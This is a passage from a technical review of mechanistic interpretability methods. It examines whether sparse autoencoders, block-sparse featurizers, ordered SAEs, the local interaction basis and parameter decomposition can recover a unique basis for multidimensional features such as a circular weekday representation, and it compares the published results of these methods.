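u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of u₁, so the two are independent. Starting with x₂ instead, or rotating the axes first, generally gives a different independent pair. A method that optimizes only for independence can therefore find independent coordinates in any such data, but those coordinates may be unrelated to hue or lightness.

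A closed curve such as the weekday circle has only one coordinate, so the remaining choice is how to label positions along it. Requiring the labels to be evenly distributed would determine them except for the starting point and direction. But the labels would then depend on how often each position occurs in the text, so more phrases like "very late on Monday" would stretch that part of the scale.

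Extra information can separate the coordinates. For example, an observed variable, such as document type, can change the distributions of the sources while leaving them independent within each type. Suppose hue and lightness, after rescaling, are independent Gaussians with variance one in novels, but hue has variance four in paint catalogues. A 45-degree mixture of the two still gives independent coordinates in novels. In the catalogues, the mixed coordinates have a covariance of magnitude 1.5, so they are dependent and the mixture is ruled out.

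Ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires more variation. The proof in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) compares 2n + 1 values of such a variable, where n is the number of coordinates whose distributions change with it, and requires the changes to be sufficiently different. A researcher could use document type or token position as the variable, but would have to check that the concepts' distributions vary enough with it.

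Another approach, called structural sparsity, assumes that each source affects only some of the measured coordinates. This assumption is harder to justify for the residual stream, because we can change its coordinate system without changing what the network computes.

Even with the extra variable, the 2023 result recovers each group of dependent sources only up to an invertible transformation within the group. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the ISA result. If hue and lightness are dependent in every type of document, the method can separate colour from other concepts but can't determine which coordinates to use for colour.

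## Constraints built into the autoencoder

Statistical conditions can identify the plane of the weekday circle but not a pair of axes inside it. Several recent designs build such conditions into the autoencoder by using whole subspaces as the units of the code, ranking the latents, or constructing the decoder directions from data points. Each design rules out some of the dictionaries that reconstruction alone would allow, but also loses some accuracy or limits what the dictionary can represent.

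### Groups of directions that switch on together

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Dalili and Mahdavi, proposes a sparse autoencoder called SASA whose units are groups of r directions. It processes an input x in three steps:

1. For each group k, the encoder computes a list of r numbers, pₖ = Eₖx.
2. A gate keeps the s groups whose lists have the greatest length ‖pₖ‖ and sets the others to zero.
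3. The decoder adds up Dₖpₖ over the groups that remain.

The numbers can be negative, so a group of two directions can reach every point of a plane. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty charges a group for every direction it passes on, which encourages it to use few dimensions. It does not depend on how a value is divided among the coordinates of an active group, so it removes the reward for extra directions that an L1 penalty creates.

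The constraints do not determine the axes inside a group. As in a linear autoencoder, replacing Eₖ with GEₖ and Dₖ with DₖG⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G leaves the group's reconstruction map DₖEₖ unchanged, and the nuclear norm depends only on this map. A general G can change the length of pₖ, and therefore which groups pass the gate, but a rotation cannot. For example, Tuesday's code might be (0.62, 0.78) on one pair of axes and (0.99, 0.11) on a rotated pair, with length one on both.

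In practice, training also rescales every decoder direction to length one. If a group's directions are not perpendicular, this rules out some rotations. Rotations of a group of six directions have 15 free angles, and the length constraint generally removes five, leaving ten.

### When one group recovers the subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that their objective finds the right subspace in an idealised case. The data contain a single feature, whose points evenly fill the sphere of radius t in an m-dimensional subspace. Each group has at least m directions, only one group may be active, and λ is between 0 and t²/m. Every best solution then sends almost all inputs to the same group, whose reconstruction map is

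DₖEₖ = (1 − λm/(2t²)) P

where P is the perpendicular projection onto the subspace. For a circle of radius one with λ = 0.1, the group returns each point at 0.9 of its true distance from the centre. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty 0.18. If two groups each covered half the circle, both would need the whole plane, because even a short arc spans it. The penalty would double without any gain in accuracy.

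The proof also works for seven exact weekday points, since they have the same variance in every direction of the plane. SASA therefore solves part of the problem, because one unit for the weekday scores better under its objective than seven.

However, the theorem considers only one feature. When several features are present, the gate also has to select the right groups, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave open whether a one-step encoder learns to do this. The objective may also fail to put separate concepts in separate groups. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, each occurs on half the inputs, and they never occur together. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.19 whether one group covers both directions or two groups cover one each. The objective can therefore leave undetermined which directions to group, as well as which axes to use inside a group.

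Real groups sometimes combine related concepts. One group in a GPT-2 SASA is active on days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional code. The group could represent a single concept of time or several concepts that share a group because they rarely apply to the same word.

The nuclear norm penalty only roughly matches a group's dimension to that of its feature. In a synthetic test with features of one to eight dimensions, groups representing one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions on average without the penalty and 4.2 with it, still about three too many. For eight-dimensional features, the average barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty also lowered the overall variance explained from 98.3% to 97.2%.

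### The comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three SAEs with ungrouped latents. All four had 24,576 decoder directions, with about 120 active per token, and were trained on 300 million tokens. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its activations. Replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%, and keeping the originals scores 100%.

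| Autoencoder | Cross-entropy score | Full first-letter absorption | Mean family absorption | Automatic interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA had much less absorption, both for first letters and for ten families of concepts such as weekdays, colours and countries. But its reconstruction lost 1.3% of the possible score, about four times as much as BatchTopK. Its groups were also harder to describe. The automatic score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity on new text, using an explanation it wrote of when the unit is active. One short explanation may not fit a group that covers several related things.

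The first-letter scores treat each coordinate inside a group as a separate latent, so rotating the group's axes could change the score even though it would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Full absorption also requires the main latents for a letter to be inactive. In SASA, all coordinates in a group switch on together and are then almost never exactly zero. If the activity threshold applies to an activation's size, a main coordinate can count as inactive only when the gate has shut off its entire group. Part of the low absorption rate may therefore come from the gate's design rather than from a better representation of the letter.

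SASA's advantage for first letters also depends on the number of active directions. With 60 active directions instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly less full absorption than SASA (14.8% against 16.3%) and slightly less mean absorption.

The family scores do not depend on a group's axes, but counting a group's whole output as one unit favours wide groups. A six-dimensional group can represent all seven weekdays at different points in its subspace, whereas if a single latent fires only on Monday, the other days count as absorbed. A fairer baseline would collect the weekday latents of an ordinary SAE and score them together.

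Changing the group width gives some idea of how much this matters. The table shows autoencoders with 12,288 directions, of which 120 are active.

| Directions per unit | Active units | Cross-entropy score | Mean first-letter absorption | Mean family absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TopK) | 120 | 99.5% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% |
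| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% |

Groups of two had about as much family absorption as single latents, although two directions are enough for a circle. Family absorption improved only in wider groups, which can hold more of a family and have an advantage under the score. First-letter absorption hardly changed with width. The ablation cannot fully separate these effects because wider groups also mean fewer active units.

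Another experiment allowed every design the same number of directions. The researchers selected either one SASA group or up to six single latents that detect a family, then trained a classifier on their activations to predict which member was present. SASA scored 86.2% and BatchTopK, an ordinary SAE, scored 68.9%. With 24 directions each, the scores rose to 94.8% and 86.7%, so the ordinary SAE did contain much of the missing information, but spread over more latents.

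Even this comparison favors broadly active units, because it included only units active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday would usually be excluded, though seven single-day latents together would identify the day perfectly.

### What the interventions test

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether Mistral 7B uses the subspaces that SASA finds. They gave the model a sentence containing a month or weekday, followed by the same sentence cut off just before that word. In layer 8, they removed the part of the earlier word's activation that lay in one group's eight-dimensional subspace.

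Removing the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, and removing the weekday group's subspace lowered the probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing random subspaces or those of other SASA groups had almost no effect. In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the month or weekday name with an unrelated noun and added twice the group's average output for such names. This raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%.

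These results are good evidence that the subspaces matter to the model, but they would be the same for any choice of axes within each subspace. The effect of removing a subspace does not depend on its basis, and neither does the average output, which the researchers computed after decoding. The measured probability also covers all month names together, so it does not show whether the model uses a particular position on the circle.

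Much of the information also seems to lie outside the selected group, since the model still produced a correct type of word more than 40% of the time. Grouping reduced the splitting considerably but did not eliminate it, as the same SASA had eight groups that responded selectively to month names, compared with 77 latents in the published SAE.

### Block-sparse successors

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed a similar family of models for vision, called block-sparse featurizers. In their Grassmannian version, the directions in each block are perpendicular to each other, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, apart from one overall scale. These constraints reduce the freedom within each block from any invertible matrix G to rotations and reflections. They argue that this remaining freedom is appropriate because a penalty that describes the feature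 itself should not depend on the axes used to write it down.

Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so the researchers chose the block size using description length, the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary. Recording which blocks are active takes far fewer bits than recording which individual latents are. With the sizes from the GPT-2 comparison, specifying 20 of 4,096 blocks takes about 179 bits, while specifying 120 of 24,576 latents takes about 1,089. For the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

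When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the average stable rank levelled off near three. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest axis, so it can be well below the number of dimensions in use. For example, they trained one block on the older image model InceptionV1. As a curve in the image turns through a full circle, the block's output winds once around one plane, twice around a second and three times around a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the variance is spread evenly within each plane, the stable rank is only 3.4, although the block uses at least six dimensions.

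On synthetic sums of known manifolds, a single block reconstructed between 93% and 97% of a feature's variance. SMixAE and MFA, two other recent designs with multidimensional units, reached 71% and 38%. MFA did poorly because it models each input as coming from one subspace, while these inputs were sums of points from several.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports less favourable results from an independent test. The researchers trained ten Grassmannian models from different seeds on 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved. On average, the best block recovered 77% of the variance. An ordinary SAE reached 65% after the researchers grouped its latents by when they were active. When the features were correlated, the SAE fell to 59%, while the Grassmannian models stayed at 77%.

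Some features occupied one block in some runs and two in others. When a feature was split, the two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even when there were as many blocks as features. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none of them needed two. The runs therefore differ in how they divide a subspace between blocks, as well as in the axes inside a block.

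Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a selection rule that stops strongly overlapping blocks from being active on the same input. Each block then has to reconstruct the feature alone, and the block selected more often eventually becomes the only one that represents it. The share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%.

Blocks of different sizes worked less well. A mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks could in principle reach a lower loss than uniform blocks, but training assigned features to blocks of the wrong size early on and did not move them. This is a failure of training, since a better solution exists under the same objective.

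### Ranking the latents

Blocks leave the axes within each block free by design. Another approach orders the latents so that earlier ones have to be useful without later ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with several nested dictionaries. The smallest contains only the first few latents, each larger one adds more, and each has to reconstruct the input on its own.

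*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes how this encourages general concepts in the early latents and reduces absorption. In the earlier example, the parent is present on 30% of inputs and the child on 10%. Suppose the parent's latent must also reconstruct the input by itself. When the child is present, the squared error of that reconstruction is 2 if the parent's latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Averaged over all inputs, absorption now adds 0.1 to the error and saves only 0.06λ in L1 penalty.

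The same term increases hedging, because the error of the parent latent alone is smallest when it is tilted 22.5 degrees towards the child. Lower absorption is also not guaranteed. In the GPT-2 comparison above, the Matryoshka SAE had the least family absorption of the three single-latent designs but the most first-letter absorption.

Latents in the same layer of nesting can still be swapped. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with an ordered SAE, in which every latent starts a new nested dictionary. The method comes from nested dropout, which trains a linear autoencoder to reconstruct its input from its first ℓ latents, for randomly chosen ℓ. If the autoencoder's decoder directions are perpendicular and the principal components all have different variances, the best solution is those components in order of decreasing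 variance, and it is unique up to sign.

Ordering the latents therefore fixes the axes of the weekday plane in the same cases as PCA does, such as when one day is more common than the others. If the data fill the circle evenly, the first latent explains half of the variance whatever its direction, and the second explains the rest, so the loss is the same at every angle.

The earlier symmetry argument also applies to Matryoshka and ordered SAEs with ReLU or TopK codes, because rotating the whole SAE rotates the reconstruction from every nested dictionary by the same amount. Ordering can distinguish latents that differ in importance, but all directions on a symmetric circle are equally important.

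Wang and colleagues state a stronger theorem for sparse codes. They claim that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and its atoms are numbered by how often they occur, every optimal solution recovers exactly those atoms in that order. One of the proof's two gaps is that it orders atoms by frequency, whereas the loss orders them by how much error they remove. Suppose that three of ten inputs contain only atom A with strength 1, and two contain only atom B with strength 2. Leaving out B adds 8 to the squared error and leaving out A adds 3, so the ordered SAE puts B first even though it is rarer.

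The proof also assumes that the best solution for the nested dictionaries taken together is also the best for the full one. These goals can conflict when atoms overlap. If an input is the sum of two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the best value for the first latent is 1 in the full code but 1.5 when it reconstructs the input alone. Raising the value slightly above 1 improves the reconstruction from the first latent more than it worsens the full one. The theorem therefore needs further assumptions, such as perpendicular atoms of similar strength.

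The ordered SAE nevertheless did well in a synthetic test with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions. The scores below are average cosine similarities after matching.

| Autoencoder | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true atoms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

If the errors of different runs were unrelated, two runs with a similarity of 0.81 to the true atoms would have a similarity of about 0.66 to each other, as the ordered SAEs do. The TopK runs resemble each other more than they resemble the true atoms, so they seem to share some mistakes. Part of the ordered SAE's success may come from its training schedule, which fixed the latents one after another. In a second synthetic test, the ordered SAE was about as consistent as the other designs and had a higher reconstruction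 error.

On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues found that ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed more on the order of their latents than Matryoshka SAEs did, but their decoder directions were less similar on average. The strict order made directions more repeatable only among the early, most important latents, up to somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048.

### Building the dictionary from data points

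Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder directions can lie. Each atom must be a weighted average of activations in the training data, with weights that are not negative and add up to one:

D = WA

The rows of A are the activations, the rows of D are the atoms, and each row of W contains the weights for one atom. Each atom is therefore a weighted average of the activations, and the set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the hull, and the researchers needed this relaxation to match the reconstruction quality of standard SAEs.

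Across four runs that differed only in their seed, TopK SAEs trained on the image model DINOv2 had an average similarity of about 0.5 after their features were matched. Archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, which vary less between runs than TopK SAEs but reconstruct less accurately.

The convex hull constraint does not determine which directions the autoencoder learns for a circle, because the hull of an evenly filled circle is a disc, which contains points in every direction of the plane. In a finite sample, the hull has corners, and training runs that share the sample could settle on the same corners. Their agreement would then partly reflect which points happened to be sampled. Training on separate samples would show how much of the agreement depends on sharing a sample.

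A high similarity score can also arise simply because the activations share a common direction. If they are not centred and half of each one's squared length lies along that direction, even averages of unrelated sets of activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 or more. The similarity between unmatched atoms would be a useful baseline.

Anchoring can also rule out a direction that a researcher wants. In the parent-child example, no input contains the child without the parent, and neither does any average of the inputs, so the pure child direction lies outside the hull. The absorbed direction, which contains both concepts, lies inside it. Centring the data first would avoid this, because the hull would then surround the origin and include every direction. But the constraint would then limit only the length of atoms, not their angle.

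### Discovered and conventional bases

A basis can be completely repeatable without being a property of the network. Using the same random seed in every run would produce identical dictionaries. A rule that always turns the first axis of the weekday plane towards Friday, the first day in alphabetical order, would do the same. Such a basis is conventional because it depends on an arbitrary choice. A basis is discovered if something in the representation favours it over its rotations, so that other reasonable methods find it too.

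Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the basis they use to read a block is a convention. None of the learned coordinates is special, so they apply PCA to the block's outputs and display the components in order of variance. This is a practical way to compare runs because the outputs do not depend on the learned axes. But for a concept like the weekday, the PCA axes would depend on how often the text mentions each day, as described earlier.

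The order of latents in an ordered SAE is a convention, because it depends on how often each concept occurs in the training text. The directions of the latents can be more than a convention. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters, changing their frequencies alters their ranking but doesn't move the clusters. Latents that point at the clusters would keep their directions, whereas the principal axes would shift. A stable dictionary made by pooling the most repeatable latents from many runs would also have to stay the same under this kind of change.

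Information from outside the activations can justify a finer division of a subspace. In the InceptionV1 block, the three planes come from how the output changes as the researchers rotate the curve in the image. Repeating the experiment with the same orientations should give the same planes, whatever axes the block had learned, but the starting angle within each plane is still arbitrary. The planes also depend on measuring orientation in equal steps, because an uneven scale would mix the single, double and triple loops.

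Labels can guide the grouping of directions in a similar way. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses the objects in images as stand-ins for concepts when training the blocks. Labels might lead different runs to group the directions in the same way, but the grouping would then depend partly on the labels. The paper notes that a model's concepts can also describe properties shared by several kinds of object, which object labels alone might split incorrectly.

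## Constraints from what the network computes

The weights that process the weekday plane are part of the network, unlike labels and word frequencies. If later layers treat one direction in the plane differently from the rest, that direction is a property of the network, regardless of the text a researcher used to train the SAE.

### Residual stream and neurons

The residual stream has no built-in axes, because the weights can compensate for a change of coordinates. If we rotate every activation x by R, a layer that reads the stream through a matrix W can use WRᵀ instead, since WRᵀRx = Wx. A layer that writes to the stream through V can use RV.

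Elhage and colleagues' version of this argument allows any invertible matrix. But many transformers divide the activation by its length before passing it to a layer, and only rotations and reflections preserve length.

Separately trained networks seem to use different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. When he applied an SAE trained on one model to the activations of another, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. (A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation.) Rotating the second model's activations to fit the first model's raised the average explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

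This is weaker evidence that the features match after the rotation, because the SAE also reconstructed random Gaussian vectors with matching mean and covariance at 0.94 to 0.98. McCann also reports decoder similarities above 0.9 between models before any rotation. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the rotations are random, since a random direction in 512 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.2 to the nearest of 16,000 others.

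Neurons do have preferred axes, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No adjustment to the surrounding weights can undo this difference for every input. The weights can compensate only for reordering the neurons or rescaling each by a positive factor.

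Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron's axis need not correspond to a concept. But each neuron also marks a direction w in the residual stream. It computes ReLU(w·x − b), where x is the activation, so its output is zero until the component of x along w exceeds a threshold. Rotating the whole network changes the raw coordinates, but it turns w and the weekday circle together, so the angle between w and Monday stays the same. The weights can therefore single out a direction in the weekday plane even though the raw coordinates cannot.

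### Adding days by rotation

A network could add one day by rotating its circular representation of the weekdays by a seventh of a turn. Engels and colleagues intervened on this circle in Mistral and found that the model's answers followed the angle. This result is consistent with addition by rotation but does not show that the network computes the sum that way.

This turn, T, leaves everything outside the weekday plane unchanged, so it identifies the plane. A change of axes G within the plane leaves the form of T unchanged if GT = TG. Only rotations combined with a uniform scaling satisfy this condition, so two of G's four free numbers remain, an angle and a scale. Unevenly stretched or skewed axes don't satisfy it. Neither do reflections, because they turn "add one day" into "subtract one day".

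But the angle of the axes remains undetermined, because turning them by 10 degrees and then adding a day gives the same result as adding the day and then turning them. This holds for any number of days, so more examples of addition don't determine the angle either.

The operation can also separate planes that statistical independence cannot. Suppose the days also appear on a second circle, where each day advances the position by two sevenths of a turn. Both positions depend on the same day, so independent subspace analysis would return one four-dimensional group. But a matrix commutes with the addition of a day only if it maps each plane to itself. A rotation in four dimensions has six free angles, and this constraint leaves two, one for each plane. If each day advanced both positions by the same angle, four would remain, and some of the remaining rotations would mix the planes.

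Many transformers have an operation of this kind built in. Rotary position embeddings rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares. The relative rotation grows with the distance between two tokens, at a different rate for each pair. The attention score is qᵀR_τk, where q is the query, k is the key and R_τ is the rotation for distance τ. Rotating one pair of coordinates by the same angle in both q and k leaves every score unchanged. The scores therefore don't determine the axes within the planes set by the design.

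### What would fix the angle

Tasks that compare days do not determine the absolute angle of each day's point. The number of days from Monday to Thursday depends only on the angle between their two points, which stays the same if both points rotate together.

Tasks in which the network must name a day provide more information. The simplest readout gives each day a score equal to the activation's component along that day's direction, and the network answers with the highest-scoring day. A dictionary with one latent per day can line up with these seven directions, and only rotations by a multiple of one seventh of a full turn preserve the alignment. Unlike the clusters in the data, these directions would stay in place if the text contained more phrases like "very late on Monday". The readout still doesn't favour any one pair of perpendicular axes, because it treats all seven days alike.

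To single out one direction, the network has to treat some days differently from others. For example, a neuron could detect weekends by reading the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday. Those two days have a component of 0.90 along it, Friday and Monday have 0.22, and the other three days have negative components. With a threshold of 0.56, the neuron is active only for Saturday and Sunday.

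If later layers used only whether this neuron is active, its direction could turn by about 21 degrees either way before a weekday crossed the threshold. Phrases that fall between days would narrow this range, and so would later layers that depend on the neuron's exact value. If many such neurons had directions spread evenly around the plane, none of those directions would stand out.

The same reasoning applies to a curve that represents a count. If a network had to break every line after 80 characters, the point for 80 would be special on its counting curve, even if all counts were equally common. No point would be special in this way if the network only compared two counts.

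### Fourier features in modular addition

Small transformers trained to add numbers on a clock face provide a case where researchers largely know the algorithm. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, trained five of them to compute x + y modulo 113, meaning the remainder after division by 113. They explain, citing work by Nanda and colleagues from 2023, that such networks tend to place numbers on circles and add the angles. In a simple version, the score for a possible answer a is

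cos(2πω(x + y − a)/113)

where ω is a frequency, the number of times the circle is traversed as the sum runs from 0 to 112. The score is highest when a is the correct answer.

Networks combine several frequencies because a single frequency separates the correct answer from the best wrong answer by a very small margin. With any single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The three most important frequencies in one of the five networks were 49, 38 and 36. If we average the scores at these frequencies with equal weights, the best wrong answer scores 0.83.

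Adding 1 to x rotates each circle by a different angle, which separates the planes for the different frequencies, as in the weekday example. Within each plane, a feature can have any phase φ, as in cos(2πωx/113 + φ). Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect up to two features per frequency, with different phases, and they leave the phase out of their labels.

The readout doesn't pick out a natural phase either. It has 113 directions in each plane, one for each answer, spaced 3.2 degrees apart. The direction for 0 is well defined, but nothing in the task makes it a better axis than the direction for 1.

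### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq and colleagues used these networks to test a method that chooses axes by their effect on the next layer. The local interaction basis (LIB) involves no training and works backwards from the output. At each layer, it takes three steps:

1. Drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest, as in ICA.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian J, a matrix of the rates at which each feature in the next layer changes as the activation moves in each direction.
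3. Choose the perpendicular axes along which these rates are largest overall, drop those with almost no effect, and scale the others by their importance.

The third step finds the eigenvectors of the average of JᵀJ. They are unique only if the eigenvalues differ, so the method can fail for the same reason as PCA. The table shows what would happen on the weekday plane if all seven days were equally common.

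| What the next layer does | Effect of a small movement, on average | Does LIB fix the angle? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the circle | Same in every direction | No |
| Gives each of the seven days a linear score | Same in every direction | No |
| Detects weekends with one neuron | Only along the neuron's direction | Yes |
| Detects each day with its own neuron | Same in every direction | No |

In the last row, the network distinguishes seven directions, but the average treats them all alike and so loses the information about which directions they are. The latents of a seven-latent SAE could still align with them.

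LIB scales each feature by its importance to later layers, so a preferred direction created by a weekend neuron can carry back to earlier layers. It would not carry back past the addition if the prompts added each number of days from zero to six equally often. The neuron's direction would then correspond to every angle of the original circle in turn, and the average would again be even.

On modular addition, LIB was better at removing irrelevant directions than at finding purer features. In the middle layer, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 3 irrelevant features with LIB across the five networks, compared with about 14 with PCA. They also took the top ten features in each of three layers and counted those for which a single frequency term explained more than 90% of the variance. LIB had 13 to 18 such features per network. PCA had as many or slightly more in four networks, but only 5 in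 the fifth, where LIB had 13.

LIB did better on small image classifiers, where it isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. It did not help much with language models. In GPT-2, the four most important directions tracked a token's position in the text, and two of them varied as waves, but most of the other directions had no clear interpretation.

The five networks were all different, so comparing them is not a cross-seed test in the sense used for SAEs. Repeated runs of LIB on one network would almost necessarily agree, because the method has no random initialisation. The software would return one set of axes even if several axes tied.

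### Dictionaries trained on the network's predictions

An SAE can also take account of later layers during training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activations with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the network. Their end-to-end SAE minimises

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where y is the network's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The SAE no longer has to reconstruct anything that does not affect the prediction. A second version adds the squared error in the activations of all later layers.

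In principle, this objective can break the symmetry of an evenly filled circle. Rotating the whole SAE leaves a loss on activations unchanged if the data look the same after the turn. A loss on predictions stays unchanged only if the later layers also respond the same way, apart from swapping the names of the days. A turn by one seventh of the circle can meet this condition, because it replaces Monday's prediction with Tuesday's, but a turn by 10 degrees generally cannot. The loss might favor some angles only very weakly, though, because an SAE that reconstructs the circle well has almost no prediction error at any angle.

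The table compares three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2. The loss increase is how much GPT-2's next-token prediction loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the activations.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

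Both end-to-end versions needed at most about half as many active latents to make similar predictions. Each decoder direction was also less similar to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, which Braun and colleagues take as a sign of less feature splitting.

Two SAEs trained only to match the network's predictions learned quite different features when their seeds differed, whereas SAEs trained to match activations in the same layer learned similar ones. Matching predictions thus seems to constrain the features less, because the network can reach the same predictions through different activations in later layers. Activations in those layers were much further from the originals when the SAE had been trained only on predictions, which supports this explanation.

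Adding the later activations to the objective restored the agreement between seeds while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. But Braun and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing each direction with its nearest counterpart in the other run. Like the 0.7 cutoff in earlier studies, this comparison could easily miss a free angle in a two-dimensional feature.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so researchers should look for them there. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any input should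 need as few of them as possible. They also required that a single component be able to handle a multidimensional representation as a whole.

That version was expensive, because every component was as large as the network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces of the form uvᵀ. Such a piece measures the input's component along v and writes that amount along u. A small auxiliary network predicts each piece's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

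m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

and requires the network's output to stay close to the original. A piece with g = 1 always stays on. Pieces with g = 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, in any combination. A penalty on g encourages the method to mark as many pieces as possible as unimportant.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled this up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the values of m that do the most damage, and penalises pieces that are important on many inputs.

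The requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination penalizes splitting. Consider a matrix that copies the weekday plane unchanged. Two pieces are enough, one for each axis. An SAE-like solution would have seven pieces, each copying the component along one day's direction, and only Monday's piece would count as important on Monday. With the other six off, the output is correct. With Tuesday's piece also on, the output is 1.47 times too long and rotated 19 degrees towards Tuesday. With all seven on, it is 3.5 times too long.

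This does not determine which two pieces to use, because any pair of axes, perpendicular or skewed, gives pieces with the same sum. On an evenly filled circle, both pieces are important on almost every input whichever axes are used, so the penalty does not distinguish between pairs of axes.

With seven exact weekday points, some choices of axes score slightly better than others. A piece does nothing on a day whose direction is perpendicular to its v, so it counts as unimportant on that day. This can happen on one day if the axes are perpendicular, which lowers the average number of important pieces from 2 to 1.86, and on two days if they are skewed, which lowers it to 1.71. There are 21 equally good choices of skewed axes, one for each pair of days, so the objective would still not determine a unique basis.

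Grouping the two pieces into one component avoids the problem, because their sum is the same for every choice of axes. In the 2025 study, pieces could be grouped by hand because the toy models' mechanisms were known. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues developed an automatic grouping method, but they did not tune it carefully and mostly interpreted single pieces.

The evidence against splitting is fairly strong. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied over an eightfold range. Transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a layer's output from its input, used almost all their available latents. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of the latents in a small transcoder when matched against a large one.

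However, some combinations of the pieces could not be removed without changing the predictions. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some pieces also took part in one computation when the input's component along v was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative.

### Agreement between decompositions

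VPD resisted splitting, but its results were not repeatable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different seeds by finding each vector's highest cosine similarity to any vector in the other run and averaging these values.

| Method | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions u | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions v | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole pieces uvᵀ | 0.28 |
| Transcoder trained on predictions | 0.44 |
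| Transcoder trained on activations | 0.81 |
| VPD before training, u and v | 0.13 |

The value for whole pieces is low partly because the similarity of two such matrices is the product of the similarities of their u and v vectors, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. Comparing the single vectors is fairer, and they are much less similar than those of the transcoder trained on activations.

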